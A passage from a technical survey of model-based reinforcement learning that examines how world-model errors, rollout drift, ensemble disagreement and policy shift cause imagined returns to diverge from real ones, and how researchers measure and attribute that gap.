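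Later work confirmed the problem in learned models. Ni and colleagues' method uses no penalties and lets rollouts run for hundreds of steps. When they stopped rollouts much earlier, its scores fell to 5 or below on 16 datasets, and its value estimates rose far above the returns it earned. Longer rollouts help because they give less weight to the value estimate at the end of the rollout. At γ = 0.99, that estimate is multiplied by 0.95 after 5 steps and by 0.08 after 256. But longer rollouts also accumulate more model error. Park, Park and colleagues try to ease this trade-off in *Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* by predicting the result of several actions at once.

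### Hallucinated values

An earlier experiment did the reverse, adding a single flaw to a perfect model. *Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models* (Aminmansour, Jafferjee and colleagues, 2020) studied agents that learn from both real and imagined steps, as in Sutton's Dyna. If the model predicts a state that the agent can never reach, real experience can't correct that state's value, which depends on how the value function was initialised and how it generalises. The paper calls such values hallucinated, and also uses the term for the values of rarely visited states.

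The test world, Borderworld, is a grid with a goal in the middle and a border that the agent can't enter. The planted flaw let the imagined agent step into the border. The experimenters also set every initial value to 1, equal to the reward for reaching the goal. With a discount of 0.95, for example, a square 20 steps from the goal has a true value of about 0.38, so a border square valued at 1 looks much better.

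The experiments compared ways of using the same flawed model. A forward model predicts what follows a state, and updates then move the values of real states towards those of imagined ones. A backward model predicts what could have preceded a state. If every update takes its target from the real state at the end of the sequence, an imagined state can receive a wrong value, but that value is never used directly to update the value of a real state.

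Over 30 runs of 250,000 steps, the agents that updated real states towards imagined ones earned a little reward early on and then stopped improving. After 100,000 steps, they assigned high values along the border, where there is no reward, and walked towards it. The two variants that used only real states as targets kept finding the goal. Some of the failing variants slowly lowered the border values, but those values misled the agent in the meantime.

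The effect was less clear in three standard tasks, where the models were learned from data and had no deliberately added flaw. With fixed models, the backward method with multi-step updates did best overall. In two of the tasks, Catcher and Puddleworld, the three variants that could learn from imagined values did worse than an agent with no model. But in Puddleworld, so did a simpler backward method that also avoids imagined targets. Aminmansour and colleagues suggest that this simpler method spread value information too slowly. The multi-step method's success may therefore be partly due to faster learning as well as safer targets.

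Letting the models learn from new experience did not remove the problem in Catcher and Puddleworld. A hallucinated value that is too low can persist because the agent avoids the states it affects and so collects no data there. An overestimated risk can persist for the same reason.

Hallucinated values and edge-of-reach states both involve learning from untrained estimates. Borderworld's false states exist only because the model is wrong, so a perfect model would remove them, whereas edge-of-reach states are real states that the model predicts correctly.

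### Perfect models in online learning

An online agent can visit the states that its value function overrates, so edge-of-reach states should cause it fewer problems. But Barkley and Fridovich-Keil found that perfect dynamics were not a complete fix for online agents either. They studied MBPO, the method of Janner and colleagues, with one-step rollouts. MBPO trains its policy and value function with soft actor-critic (SAC), which can also run on real experience alone. MBPO matched or beat SAC on six tasks from OpenAI Gym, the benchmark that its reputation is based on. It never did better than a random policy on six tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, which uses the same physics engine.

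When the true simulator replaced its learned model, MBPO began to learn in tasks where it had failed completely, so model error had been part of the problem. MBPO had also severely underestimated values, and using the simulator greatly reduced this error. But on four of the six tasks in this test, MBPO still did not consistently learn faster than plain SAC.

One possible cause was the amount of training. MBPO made 20 updates for every real step, while SAC made one, and networks that train heavily on changing data can lose their ability to learn. When the policy and value networks were regularly reset, MBPO with its learned model outperformed SAC without resets on two tasks with a four-legged robot. SAC with the same resets still did better than MBPO on most tasks.

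Palenicek, Lutter and colleagues (2024), in *Diminishing Return of Value Expansion Methods*, tested value expansion, a more limited use of models. It runs the model for a few steps from a real state and uses the predicted rewards to improve a value target or a policy update. On five control tasks, replacing the learned model with the simulator helped only slightly. The best gain from rollouts was about 20%, which came from using them for value targets, and horizons beyond five steps rarely helped further. Long horizons in policy updates hurt performance even with perfect dynamics, in some runs because the gradients exploded. A method that used recorded real sequences instead of a model performed about as well.

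Palenicek and colleagues left out methods like MBPO, which train on imagined steps as if they were real, because they thought it obvious that a perfect model could help such methods without limit. That is true if the agent uses the model for complete episodes, which amounts to unlimited practice in the environment, but it doesn't follow if the agent keeps its short rollouts, as in the experiments of Sims and colleagues and of Barkley and Fridovich-Keil.

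A year later, *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL* (Barkley and Fridovich-Keil, 2025), by two of the same researchers, traced MBPO's failures to the learned model after all. In a task where a simulated humanoid must stand up, one network predicted both the change in the robot's state and the reward. Because the two were on different scales, the network learned the reward poorly and predicted values near zero when the true rewards were well above zero. Most of the training data came from the model, so the value function learned to predict very low returns. This is the reverse of exploitation, because the model underestimated the reward for good behaviour.

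Putting the predicted quantities on a common scale let the agent improve. Predicting the next state directly, instead of the change from the current one, reduced the model's uncertainty and improved the agent further. With both changes, MBPO beat SAC on five of seven tasks where MBPO had previously failed. Methods that filter, penalise or reject uncertain imagined data had the same problem and needed the same changes.

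The 2024 and 2025 results are hard to reconcile, because a perfect model should be at least as useful as a repaired one. Some of the difference may come from the tasks, which overlap only in part. The perfect-model test included some tasks where MBPO had already been learning. The 2025 repairs also failed to bring MBPO up to SAC on the two Hopper tasks. In the earlier experiment, the learned model had its largest errors on Hopper, and even the true simulator did not bring MBPO up to SAC there.

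## Measurements of the states visited in the model and in reality

An experimenter can find where imagined states diverge from real ones by running the same policy in the world model and in the environment and comparing the states it visits. Retraining an agent with the true dynamics can show that a model's errors matter, but not where this divergence occurs.

### Counting states in small worlds

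Meyer, White and Machado (2023), in *Harnessing Discrete Representations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, made this comparison in three grid worlds that the agent sees as images. They are an empty room with 64 possible states, a room with a gap in its dividing wall (172 states), and a room with a key and a locked door (292 states). In the two larger worlds, the environment replaces about one action in ten with a different, random one. Several next states are then possible, so checking a single prediction against a single outcome would count a correct model as wrong when it predicts a possible state that doesn't occur.

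Meyer and colleagues therefore compared whole distributions. They fixed a policy, ran it for 10,000 episodes in the environment and 10,000 in the model, and recorded where the runs were at each of 30 steps. They measured the difference at each step with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ p(s) · ln(p(s)/q(s))

The sum is over all states s. p(s) is the share of real runs in state s at that step, and q(s) is the share of imagined runs. The result is zero if the shares agree in every state, and positive otherwise.

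The risky action from the first section gives a small case with two states, alive and dead. After one step, 80% of the real runs and 95% of the imagined ones are alive, so the divergence is

0.8 × ln(0.8/0.95) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.05) = 0.14

After ten steps, 11% of the real runs and 60% of the imagined ones are still alive, and the divergence is 0.53. After fifty steps it is only 0.08, because nearly all runs, real and imagined, have ended in death by then. The model is as wrong as before, so a falling curve doesn't mean that its predictions have improved. The order of the two distributions also matters, and swapping them at ten steps gives 0.71 instead of 0.53. In the original order, the divergence is infinite if the real runs reach a state that the imagined runs never reach.

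The models in the study were trained on a million steps of random walking. In the empty room, the test policy also moved at random, and the models reproduced its states almost perfectly. In the room with the wall, the test policy explored the right half. Models whose latent state was a vector of real numbers rarely got the imagined agent through the gap, and the divergence between their imagined states and the real ones rose steadily from about step 14. In the room with the key, where the test policy headed straight for the goal, these models went wrong earlier, when the agent should have picked up the key, and again at the door.

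A random walker seldom picks up the key or opens the door, and can do each only once per episode, so the training data contained few examples. When the network that predicted the transitions was small, models with discrete latent codes predicted these rare events better than the other models did. Beyond a certain network size, all the models did equally well. A larger network learned the crossings from the same data, so scarce data alone doesn't explain the missing crossings.

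This method works only when there are few enough states to count. With 292 states, 10,000 runs give an average of 34 runs per state. A robot's joint angles vary continuously, so two runs almost never reach exactly the same state.

### Three kinds of rollout in Dreamer's world model

*Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) compared individual model rollouts for simulated robots with what the simulator did under the same actions. The paper studied the recurrent state-space model, the type of world model that Dreamer uses. The model's latent state consists of a memory that the network updates at every step and a random part that it samples from a distribution. The model can compute this distribution as a prior, using only the memory and the last action, or as a posterior, which also uses the new image.

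During training, the model learns to reconstruct the images and rewards from its latent state. Training also reduces the KL divergence between posterior and prior, so that the model can later run without images. But this comparison covers only one step at a time, and each step starts from a latent state that already includes the latest real image. In imagination, the prior has to predict many steps from its own output.

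Berger and colleagues compared three kinds of rollout:

- In a corrected rollout, the model predicts only one step at a time, always from a latent state that a real observation has just updated. The policy acts on these updated states.
- In a free rollout, the model receives no observations after the start, and the policy reacts to the imagined states. Dreamer trains its policy on rollouts of this kind.
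- In a replayed rollout, the model also receives no observations, but the actions are a fixed sequence copied from a corrected rollout.

A corrected and a replayed rollout contain the same actions, so any difference between them comes from the prior's accumulated errors and its random sampling. A free rollout differs from a replayed one only in that the policy chooses the actions in response to the imagined states. This can make the error worse if a wrong state prompts an action the policy would not have taken in reality. It can also help, because a fixed sequence of actions may stop suiting the imagined state. Berger and colleagues used this weakness of replayed rollouts to find states where the model was very uncertain.

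They trained agents on four simulated tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, and making a cheetah, a one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker move fast. Each task had five training runs of a million steps, with different random seeds. They then ran the trained policies for 50 steps from 1,000 random starting states per run. They did this with two versions of the model, one with continuous and one with categorical latent states.

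Berger and colleagues measured ensemble disagreement as the spread of predictions from five additional networks trained to predict the next latent state. To measure the true error, they trained a decoder to read the robot's body position from the latent state. They then put the simulator into the matching physical state, carried out the rollout's actions and compared the simulator's positions with the decoded ones. They did this for the ten starting states with the lowest disagreement in each training run, which they treated as familiar, and the ten with the highest, which they treated as unfamiliar. Like the experiments that substitute the true dynamics, this measurement needs a resettable simulator, and it also needs recordings of the physical state to train the decoder.

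### Drift back to familiar states

Corrected rollouts from familiar starts stayed accurate. Those from unfamiliar starts began with large errors, which shrank as observations came in. In free rollouts, the error built up from both kinds of start, yet disagreement stayed low and flat for all 50 steps after a familiar start. After an unfamiliar start, disagreement began high but quickly fell to the same low level, while the error remained.

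Berger and colleagues attribute this to an attraction toward familiar regions of the latent space. Suppose the imagined cheetah stumbles in a way that is rare in the data. The prior's predictions then return to latent states typical of normal running, where the five networks had plenty of training data and make similar predictions, even though the same actions in the simulator would leave the cheetah lying on its back.

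Models that predict physical quantities directly tend to fail more visibly. For comparison, Berger and colleagues used an ensemble that predicted the positions and speeds of a similar simulated cheetah. From an unfamiliar start, its rollout became unstable, its error grew, and its members disagreed strongly. Penalties based on ensemble disagreement were developed largely for models of this kind, and would miss an error that leads back to a familiar latent state.

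The evidence for the attraction itself is a set of plots. Berger and colleagues projected the latent states onto two dimensions, drew arrows for the typical movement from one step to the next, and overlaid individual rollouts. In all four tasks, rollouts from unfamiliar starts joined the main stream of arrows. The plots show only the best training run for each task and the rollouts with the most extreme disagreement, and a two-dimensional projection can hide movement in other directions. Berger and colleagues call the analysis qualitative and present its results as observations rather than definitive findings.

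The result about disagreement is better supported because it averages over 500 rollouts at each step in each setting. Even so, the fall in disagreement after unfamiliar starts may partly reflect selection, since the starting states were chosen for having the most extreme values out of many, and whatever follows an extreme value tends to be less extreme. Selection can't explain the result for familiar starts, where disagreement stayed flat while the error grew.

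Averaged over 5,000 rollouts per setting, free rollouts also predicted systematically more reward than the simulator gave for the same actions, whereas corrected rollouts predicted rewards accurately. Berger and colleagues suggest that the agent tends to do well in the familiar regions, so rollouts that drift back to them overestimate the reward.

This overestimate may exaggerate the gap between the policy's imagined and real return, because the simulated reward came from replaying the imagined actions without feedback. A policy acting in the environment would observe the robot stumbling and respond. A running robot can fall because the replayed actions are slightly mistimed, even if the model's prediction of the policy's return is about right.

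### Disagreement in other latent models

Two later studies tested disagreement in world models of a different design, with a pretrained, frozen image encoder. Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, trained three predictors on Push-T, the task of pushing a T-shaped block. They also trained a small network to read the block's position from the latent state, so they could measure errors in pixels of the simulator's image.

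The rank correlation between disagreement and position error was 0.56 one step ahead and fell to 0.22 by step 15 of an imagined rollout. Pooling all the steps of a rollout would make disagreement look more useful, because disagreement and error both grow with time, but the step number alone ranked the pooled errors just as well.

The attraction did not appear here, since disagreement kept rising over 50 steps. But disagreement failed in another way when Khan and Šiljak changed the environment during a run. They let the predictors see real images and predict only one step ahead, so that they had a chance to notice the change:

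| Change during the run | Position error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor | × 2.79 | × 0.77 |
| More friction between pusher and block | × 1.45 | × 1.07 |
| Different lighting, same physics | × 1.04 | × 1.13 |

The block moved exactly as before under different lighting, so the small rise in error comes from the network that reads the position. Disagreement rose most for the lighting change, the only one that did not affect the physics, and fell when the floor became slippery.

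Khan and Šiljak traced this to the predictors ignoring the block's motion. Each predictor receives three successive images, which together show how the block is moving. Replacing the two earlier images with copies of the latest removed all sign of motion but changed the prediction error on the slippery floor by less than 3%. On the normal floor, the block moves only while the pusher touches it, so the predictors could do well in training without using its motion. Because all three ignored the motion, it did not make their predictions differ. They had received only about 5% of the training steps of the published model they were copying, which may affect the levels of disagreement, but the published model ignored the motion too.

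In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, Vakalis (2026) found that the value of disagreement depends on how close the agent stays to the training data. Disagreement among five predictors of the same general design had a correlation of 0.68 with later errors in the latent state when the situations came from a policy trained for the task, but 0.03 when they came from random behaviour. The predictions also moved towards the training data, as the attraction would imply, but the full pattern Vakalis had specified in advance did not appear.

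In another test, which mixed familiar and unfamiliar situations, Vakalis found that disagreement correlated with error at 0.78 for TD-MPC2 and 0.42 for LeWorldModel. A developer would have to check this correlation separately for each type of model, and at the rollout lengths the agent will use.

### Comparing latent states directly

When nobody can reset the simulator or read the physical state, researchers can compare latent states. They let the model run freely on a recorded sequence of actions and compare its latent states with those that the encoder computes from the recorded images. This needs only recordings, but the distances have no natural unit. *Rollout-Decoded Reconstruction for Long-Horizon Prediction in Latent World Models* (2026) therefore divides them by the average distance between the latent states of unrelated moments. On that scale, the distance for its free-running rollouts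 ended up close to 1, so they were about as far from the true state as a randomly chosen latent state. A latent state at that distance can still be an ordinary one, which is what the attraction would produce.

*Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) used a score that reaches 100% when the free-running latent states match the encoded ones exactly. On the cart-and-pole task, TD-MPC2 scored 97% after ten steps when it received the physical state and 30% when it received images, though it solved the task either way. For a version of TD-MPC2 trained on 30 tasks, the score had no clear relation to reward across those tasks (rank correlation of −0.11).

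To find out how an agent could succeed with such poor predictions, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider removed TD-MPC2's learned reward, value and policy networks and planned with the latent dynamics alone. The image-based agent's reward dropped sharply, so the removed networks had been making up for the poor dynamics. The low scores may also exaggerate the problem for the trained agent, because the recordings came from a random policy, chosen to cover many states, and a good policy may rarely visit some of them.

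Researchers can also compare collections of latent states without counting them. In *Normalizing Flows are Capable World Models*, Li, Park and colleagues (2026) used the Fréchet distance, which compares the means and spreads of two collections. For one-dimensional states, it is the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. They trained five world models on recordings of the Atari game Boxing in which the opponent often acted at random. Each model then continued 50,000 recorded situations for 20 steps under the recorded actions, and they measured the distance between the resulting states and the training data. As a control, they measured the same distance for the real states at those moments.

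| World model | Distance of imagined states | Distance of real states | Return of the trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFWM | 0.0026 | 0.0020 | 77 |
| DreamerV3, with a three-frame memory | 0.316 | 0.013 | 64 |
| JEDI | 1.456 | 0.0025 | 54 |
| SMWM | 0.049 | 0.0024 | 41 |
| LeWorldModel | 0.077 | 0.0010 | −35 |

Each model has its own latent space, so distances are comparable only within a row. NFWM, the model that Li and colleagues propose, had the smallest drift and the best policy. Among the other models, the two columns of distances don't predict the return well. JEDI's imagined states were about 580 times as far from the training data as the real ones, and DreamerV3's were 25 times as far, yet both models improved their policies. LeWorldModel's were 77 times as far, and training in that model changed the policy's return from small positive to large negative. Li and colleagues suggest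 that JEDI and DreamerV3 may have kept their gains because they sample from several possible futures, whereas LeWorldModel predicts a single one. The distances come from one trained copy of each model, so they don't show how much the drift varies between training runs.

Measuring a rollout's distance from the training data also gives a good score to rollouts that return to familiar but wrong states. *Density-Guided Bootstrap Boundaries for Latent World-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Gupta and Lee, 2026) uses a related signal, the estimated density of recorded latent states, to decide how much of a rollout to use. Gupta and Lee caution that nobody has established that predictions in sparse regions are inaccurate. If Berger and colleagues are right that rollouts are attracted to familiar states, predictions in dense regions aren't necessarily accurate.

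### Large harmless differences and small harmful ones

None of these measures accounts for the agent's goal. In the safe-or-risky example, a model that put the risk of death at 0.6 would have a KL divergence of 0.64 after ten risky steps, compared with 0.53 for the model that puts it at 0.05. The first model is worse by this measure, but it leads the agent to the right choice.

A distance over the whole latent state can also hide errors that matter for the task. In a task that rewards a simulated cheetah for speed, Vakalis tested whether LeWorldModel could predict how a change in the actions would affect the speed five steps later. The predicted change in the whole latent state had nearly the right direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.85 to 0.89 to the real change (1 would mean exactly the same direction). But the part of the predicted change that determined the speed was almost unrelated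 to the real one, and 1.7 to 2.6 times too large. In all three trained copies, predicting no effect on the speed would have been more accurate.

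## Telling model error from policy shift and value error

When an agent earns less in the environment than its training predicted, the world model, the reward predictor or the value function could be wrong, and the policy may have moved to states with little training data. Each problem needs a different fix. A developer can separate most of them by comparing a few returns, but part of the shortfall often has two causes.

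### What counts as a shift

Researchers disagree about whether a change of policy is a shift. In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) reserve the word for a change in the process that generates the agent's experience. They divide this process into five parts, which produce the starting state, the observation, the executed action, the next state and the reward, and they count a shift only when the rule behind at least one part changes. For example, if obstacles move one cell per step under a fixed rule, the agent keeps seeing new states but there is no shift until the rule changes, such as to two cells per step. Updating the policy through learning doesn't count as a shift, but running the same policy network at lower numerical precision can.

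In offline reinforcement learning, "policy shift" means the learned policy's move away from the data policy, which this taxonomy leaves out. Such a move calls for different handling of old recordings than a change in dynamics does. If a floor becomes slippery, recordings from the dry floor do not match the new dynamics, and a developer might discard them. If only the policy has changed, the recordings are still correct but may not cover the states the policy now visits, so the developer should add to them.

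Wibowo and colleagues note that a world model's bias doesn't imply that the environment has changed. But an agent that trains in a biased model and then acts in the environment does encounter different transition dynamics, which would satisfy their definition of a shift between training and deployment.

They leave open how to identify an unknown source from observed data, and give an example of why this is hard. Suppose an agent begins 70% of its episodes on the left, and its camera image is correct. Later it begins only 30% of them there, but the camera now mirrors the image. The agent still sees "left" 70% of the time because the two changes cancel out. Similarly, an imagined return can match the real one because two errors of opposite sign cancel out.

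### Model bias and policy shift in one ratio

Luo, Li and colleagues (2024), in *SAMBO-RL*, separate the two causes by comparing how probable a trajectory is in the training data and in the environment. A trajectory's probability is that of its starting state, multiplied at every step by the probability of the action and the probability of the next state. If both cases have the same starting states, that factor cancels:

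training probability / real probability = ∏ q(s′|s,a)/p(s′|s,a) × ∏ π_c(a|s)/π(a|s)

The symbol ∏ means a product over all steps. The true dynamics are p and the current policy is π, while q and π_c are the dynamics and the policy that produced the training data. Luo and colleagues call the first product model bias and the second policy shift. Training gives a trajectory's return too much weight if its ratio is above 1 and too little if it is below.

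The probability of surviving the risky action from the first section ten times in a row is 0.95¹⁰ = 0.60 in the model and 0.8¹⁰ = 0.11 in the environment, so the model bias is about 5.6. If the data policy took the risky action half the time and the current policy always takes it, the policy shift is 0.5¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. Imagined rollouts under the current policy contain only model bias, because the current policy chose the actions, while real recordings contain only policy shift, because the true dynamics produced the next states.

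Luo and colleagues illustrate both in a one-dimensional grid world, where the agent starts in a random cell, moves left or right, and earns rewards in certain cells. Even a slight model bias distorted the value estimates enough to lead agents away from the best policy. When the model overestimated, the policy reached the best possible return at first but quickly fell below it.

In training on recordings alone, policy shift instead kept the policy close to the data policy and slowed learning, because recorded rewards count in proportion to how often the data policy earned them. If the current policy reaches a good state and action nine times as often as the data policy did, that reward gets a ninth of its proper weight.

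Their remedy changes the reward to

log r + α · log(p/q) + β · log(π/π_c)

where α and β set the strength of the two corrections. The first correction penalises imagined transitions that the model makes too likely. The second rewards actions that the data policy seldom took. In the grid world, the first kept the return near the optimum with both an overestimating and an underestimating model, and the second sped up learning.

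Since p and π_c are usually unknown, Luo and colleagues train classifiers on example transitions to estimate the ratios. One classifier takes a state, an action and a next state and estimates the probability C that the transition came from the environment. With equal amounts of real and imagined data on the risky action, a perfect classifier would assign a survival C = 0.8/(0.8 + 0.95) = 0.46. The odds C/(1 − C) are then 0.84, which is p/q, the measure of the model's error. For a death, the odds are 0.2/0.05 = 4.

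### Measuring the gap one component at a time

The ratio covers only transitions and actions. A developer who also suspects the reward predictor or the value function can arrange familiar comparisons in a sequence, changing one component at each step and keeping the policy fixed. The numbers here are invented:

| Measurement | Return | Drop | Source of the drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value function's estimate at the starting states | 300 | – | – |
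| Policy run in the world model | 180 | 120 | Value function |
| Same imagined states, scored by the true reward | 150 | 30 | Reward predictor |
| Policy run in the environment | 110 | 40 | Dynamics |

The total overestimate of 190 points consists of 120 points of value error, 30 of reward error and 40 of dynamics error. Timor and colleagues separate reward error from dynamics error in their bound, and here a developer measures both. A better world model could directly remove at most the 70 points that come from these two errors.

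All four measurements need the same policy, starting states and discount, and the imagined rollouts must run to the end of the task. If they stop after 16 steps and the value function estimates the remaining return, the second row will include value error. The right standard for the value function is 180 if it learned from imagined experience and 110 if it learned from real experience.

Running the data policy gives a second comparison. Suppose its return is 100 in the model and 95 in the environment, a gap of 5. The current policy's gap is 70, so the gap grew by 65 as the policy changed. The real return still rose from 95 to 110, a gain of 15, though the model predicted a gain of 80. The model ranks these two policies correctly, so they give no evidence of exploitation in the sense of a reversed ranking. Real tests of policies saved during training could still reveal some. If an earlier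 policy had a return of 130 in the environment and 160 in the model, the later training was exploitation, because it raised the model return to 180 while the real return fell to 110.

Measuring differences this small also requires enough real episodes. If returns vary between episodes with a standard deviation of 50, the average of 25 episodes has a standard error of 10. Twenty-five episodes are therefore enough to detect a dynamics error of 40, but detecting the data policy's gap of 5 would take around 400.

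Skipping the intermediate rows can lead a developer to blame the wrong component. In tasks where the agent failed to learn, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil saw value estimates that were either near zero or around −10⁸. The value function seemed to be at fault, so they first stabilised it with layer normalisation, a standard way to keep a network's internal numbers in range. The extreme estimates became rarer, but the agent still did worse than one without a model.

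They then trained the world model separately on experience from an agent that had learned the task, releasing the data gradually as if the agent were still learning. Even without the failing policy's data, the model predicted rewards that were far too low, so poor data couldn't be the explanation. The value estimates rose once the researchers repaired the reward predictor. In the table's terms, a value function that had accurately learned the model's low rewards would have shown little error in the second row, and the fault would have appeared in the third.

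Value functions can also have errors of their own. *TD-M(PC)²* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared the values predicted by TD-MPC2 with the average real return over 100 episodes. The overestimate was 15% for a one-legged robot with four action dimensions, 231% for a simulated dog with 36, and 746% and 2,159% on two tasks for a humanoid with 61. This comparison uses only the first and last rows of the table, so the percentages alone don't identify the cause.

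Lin and colleagues attribute the value overestimate to a mismatch between two policies. TD-MPC2's planner chooses the actions in the environment, while the value function estimates the return of a simpler policy network. If that network favours an overrated action and the planner avoids it, the agent never collects the experience that would correct the estimate. Edge-of-reach states similarly lead to untrained values, but the cause is the length of the rollouts.

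The real return must therefore come from the policy that the value function describes, as it did in Lin and colleagues' test. If the planner gets a higher return than the policy network, comparing the network's value with the planner's return will make an accurate value function look too low. Spieler and Behnke report that TD-MPC2 underestimated values, with much larger errors when it was trained without its planner. They too stress that the policy and the value function need to match.

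### Why the shares are not unique

A perfect model would close the whole 70-point gap between the model and the environment, and returning to the data policy would close 65 points of it. These reductions add up to 135 points because both include the 65 that arise only when the model is wrong and the policy goes where it is wrong, so they can't be treated as separate shares of the gap.

Luo and colleagues' ratio doesn't separate model error from the effects of policy shift. Its policy factor compares only action probabilities, so any extra prediction errors under a new policy go into the model factor, even when they arise only because the policy changed. For imagined rollouts under the current policy, the ratio counts the whole dynamics error as model bias.

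The order of the comparisons can change the shares too. The table corrected the reward first and the dynamics second. A developer could instead run the policy in the environment and score the real states with the learned reward predictor. Suppose this gives 125:

| Order | Reward error | Dynamics error |
|---|---|---|
| Reward first | 180 − 150 = 30 | 150 − 110 = 40 |
| Dynamics first | 125 − 110 = 15 | 180 − 125 = 55 |
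| Average | 22.5 | 47.5 |

The reward predictor accounts for a loss of 30 points on imagined states but only 15 on real ones. This could happen if the dynamics model lets the imagined robot pass through a wall into a room whose reward the predictor overestimates. The real robot never reaches that room, so correcting the dynamics model would make that reward error harmless.

Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues (2021), in *Why did the distribution change?*, describe the same problem for any system of connected causes. If an analyst replaces old mechanisms with new ones one at a time, each one's contribution depends on which others have already been replaced. They average each contribution over all possible orders, which gives its Shapley value, a concept from cooperative game theory. The shares then add up to the whole change, and a mechanism that makes no difference in any combination gets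 zero. A share can be negative if one error partly offsets another. *A Unified Approach to Interpretable Causal Root Cause Attribution* (2026) describes this averaging as the basis of a method for finding root causes.

Averaging removes the dependence on order, but the separate rows are more useful for choosing a repair because the average doesn't predict a repair's effect. With this policy, fixing the reward predictor would lower the imagined return by 30 if the dynamics were still wrong and by 15 if they had already been fixed, never by the average of 22.5. Further training changes the policy, so all the numbers must then be remeasured.

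### Finding the steps that matter

The same averaging can show at which steps in an episode the model's errors affected the return. *Counterfactual Debugging the World Model Transfer Gap* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2026) starts from one recorded real trajectory and mixes it with the model's predictions. At chosen steps, the model's prediction replaces the recorded outcome. The other steps keep their recorded outcomes until the run leaves the recorded path, and from there the model generates everything, so the environment never has to restart from a chosen state. A step's Shapley value is the average effect on the return, over such mixtures, of using the model's prediction at that step.

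The number of mixtures doubles with each added step, so trying them all is impossible for long episodes. Li and colleagues first treat each half of the trajectory as one unit, then repeatedly halve the segments that show an effect and drop the rest. For a game of about 1,860 steps, this takes 11 rounds.

A test of the method used the Atari game Pong, with an unchanged simulator standing in for the model and a disturbed one for the real world. The policy scored 21 in the first and 15 in the second, where the screen went blank at 15 steps. Only two of these blackouts caused the lower score. One came at step 536, but the agent didn't lose the point until step 600, so a developer looking only at the frames just before the loss would have missed it.

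With learned models, the ranking was checked by putting real transitions back into imagined rollouts until the model predicted the true outcome. For DIAMOND, a world model that generates images, this took an average of 2.7 transitions per rollout across 14 Pong rollouts of 100 steps. Choosing steps by the size of their prediction error took 6.0 transitions when the error was measured in images and 7.3 when it was measured in latent states. In one rollout, DIAMOND showed the ball getting past the opponent at step 66, and restoring the real transition at step 61 corrected the score.

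The results were weaker for LeWorldModel on a cube task. The model predicted success in 21 of 23 episodes that had failed, and replacing fewer than five of the ten blocks of actions corrected the prediction in only 18 of 45 failures. The halving procedure relies on the harmful errors being few and not cancelling each other, which seems to fit the Pong rollouts better than the cube task. The procedure locates the harmful steps but doesn't distinguish wrong transitions from wrong rewards.

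### Working without a simulator

On a physical robot, the 150 is the hardest number to get, because it requires the true reward of states that exist only in the model. Making the comparison in the other order avoids this: the developer runs the policy on the robot, records the states and rewards, and applies the learned reward predictor to the recorded states. The difference between the predicted and recorded rewards is the reward error on real states, which is 15 in the example. The recordings must be kept out of the training data and should come from the current policy.

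To test the dynamics, the developer can feed the recorded actions into the model from the recorded starting state and compare the predicted states with the real ones. *Physical AI* lists an equivalent test for simulators, replaying identical commands in simulation and on hardware. Typical symptoms of wrong dynamics are overshooting, slow responses, and unexpected slipping or jamming. A fixed action sequence can also go wrong where a policy would have corrected itself, as with the replayed rollouts in Dreamer's model. Replay alone would not reveal a faulty success test, such as the one *Physical AI* describes that accepts a part inserted to the right depth even though the part would not hold in a real fixture.

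Classifiers can use the same recordings, but they can confuse policy shift with model error. Suppose the risky action appears nine times as often in the imagined data as in the real data because the current policy prefers it. Even if the model were perfect, a classifier would then give every transition after that action one-to-nine odds of being real, solely because the policy had changed.

In *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning*, Eysenbach, Chaudhari and colleagues (2020) solve this with a second classifier whose only inputs are the state and the action. For a perfect model, it also gives odds of one to nine, so dividing the first classifier's odds by the second's gives 1, the correct ratio. For the faulty model in the earlier example, the division correctly gives 0.84 for survival and 4 for death. Their agents did considerably worse without the second classifier.

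Luo and colleagues use a single classifier for transitions and assume that each state and action is equally common in the recorded and imagined data. Policy shift violates this assumption, so some of what their method treats as model bias may be policy shift. Their rollouts last at most five steps and start from recorded states, which limits the mismatch in states but not in actions. They name inaccurate classifiers as the method's main limitation. On one dataset, they had to freeze the transition classifier partway through training to keep it stable.

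The classifier also needs the action as an input. Eysenbach and colleagues built two versions of a grid world, one of which swapped the effects of "up" and "down" in a single state. Under a random policy, each next state was equally common in both versions, so a method that ignored the action could not detect the difference and never succeeded. Their method, which used the action, succeeded in 80% of trials.

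Tracking the classifiers' estimate during training can also show when a policy starts to rely on a difference between two environments. Eysenbach and colleagues trained a robot arm in a simulator where every joint worked, but one joint was broken in the target environment. For the first 100,000 steps they recorded the estimated log(p/q) without using it. It fell steadily, which suggests that the arm was learning to use the joint that would not work. The simulator's dynamics stayed the same throughout, so the fall came from changes in the policy. After they added the estimate to the reward, the estimate rose, reaching zero after about a million steps.

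This test needs some real experience from the target environment, and with only a few transitions the classifiers overfitted without input noise. It also assumes that both worlds have the same reward function, so it can't detect a faulty reward predictor. The estimate is no longer an independent check if the model is trained to produce transitions that the classifier labels as real, as in *Mismatched No More* (2021).

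An offline developer cannot run the current policy, so they cannot measure the 110 directly. In principle, they could estimate it by reweighting old recordings by the policy ratio. But if the current policy always takes an action that the data policy took half the time at each step, only about one recorded run in a thousand matches it for ten steps.

### A diagnosis that cleared the model

Nijjer (2026), in *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets*, tested the components of a Dreamer agent to find out why it forgot old tasks. The agent learned four small grid-world tasks in sequence and kept all its recordings, so its world model continued to train on every task. In all three runs, the agent still lost much of its skill at crossing a room with obstacles, one of the four tasks, and its final return there was between 0.25 and 0.51.

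Nijjer found almost no measurable forgetting in the world model. Its reward predictor separated successful steps from unrewarded ones as well as it had just after learning the task; the ratios of later to earlier performance were 0.99, 1.06 and 1.01. It did nearly as well on the failing policy's episodes, so its accuracy was not limited to old, successful recordings. Value estimates stayed high, and the model still detected when an episode had ended.

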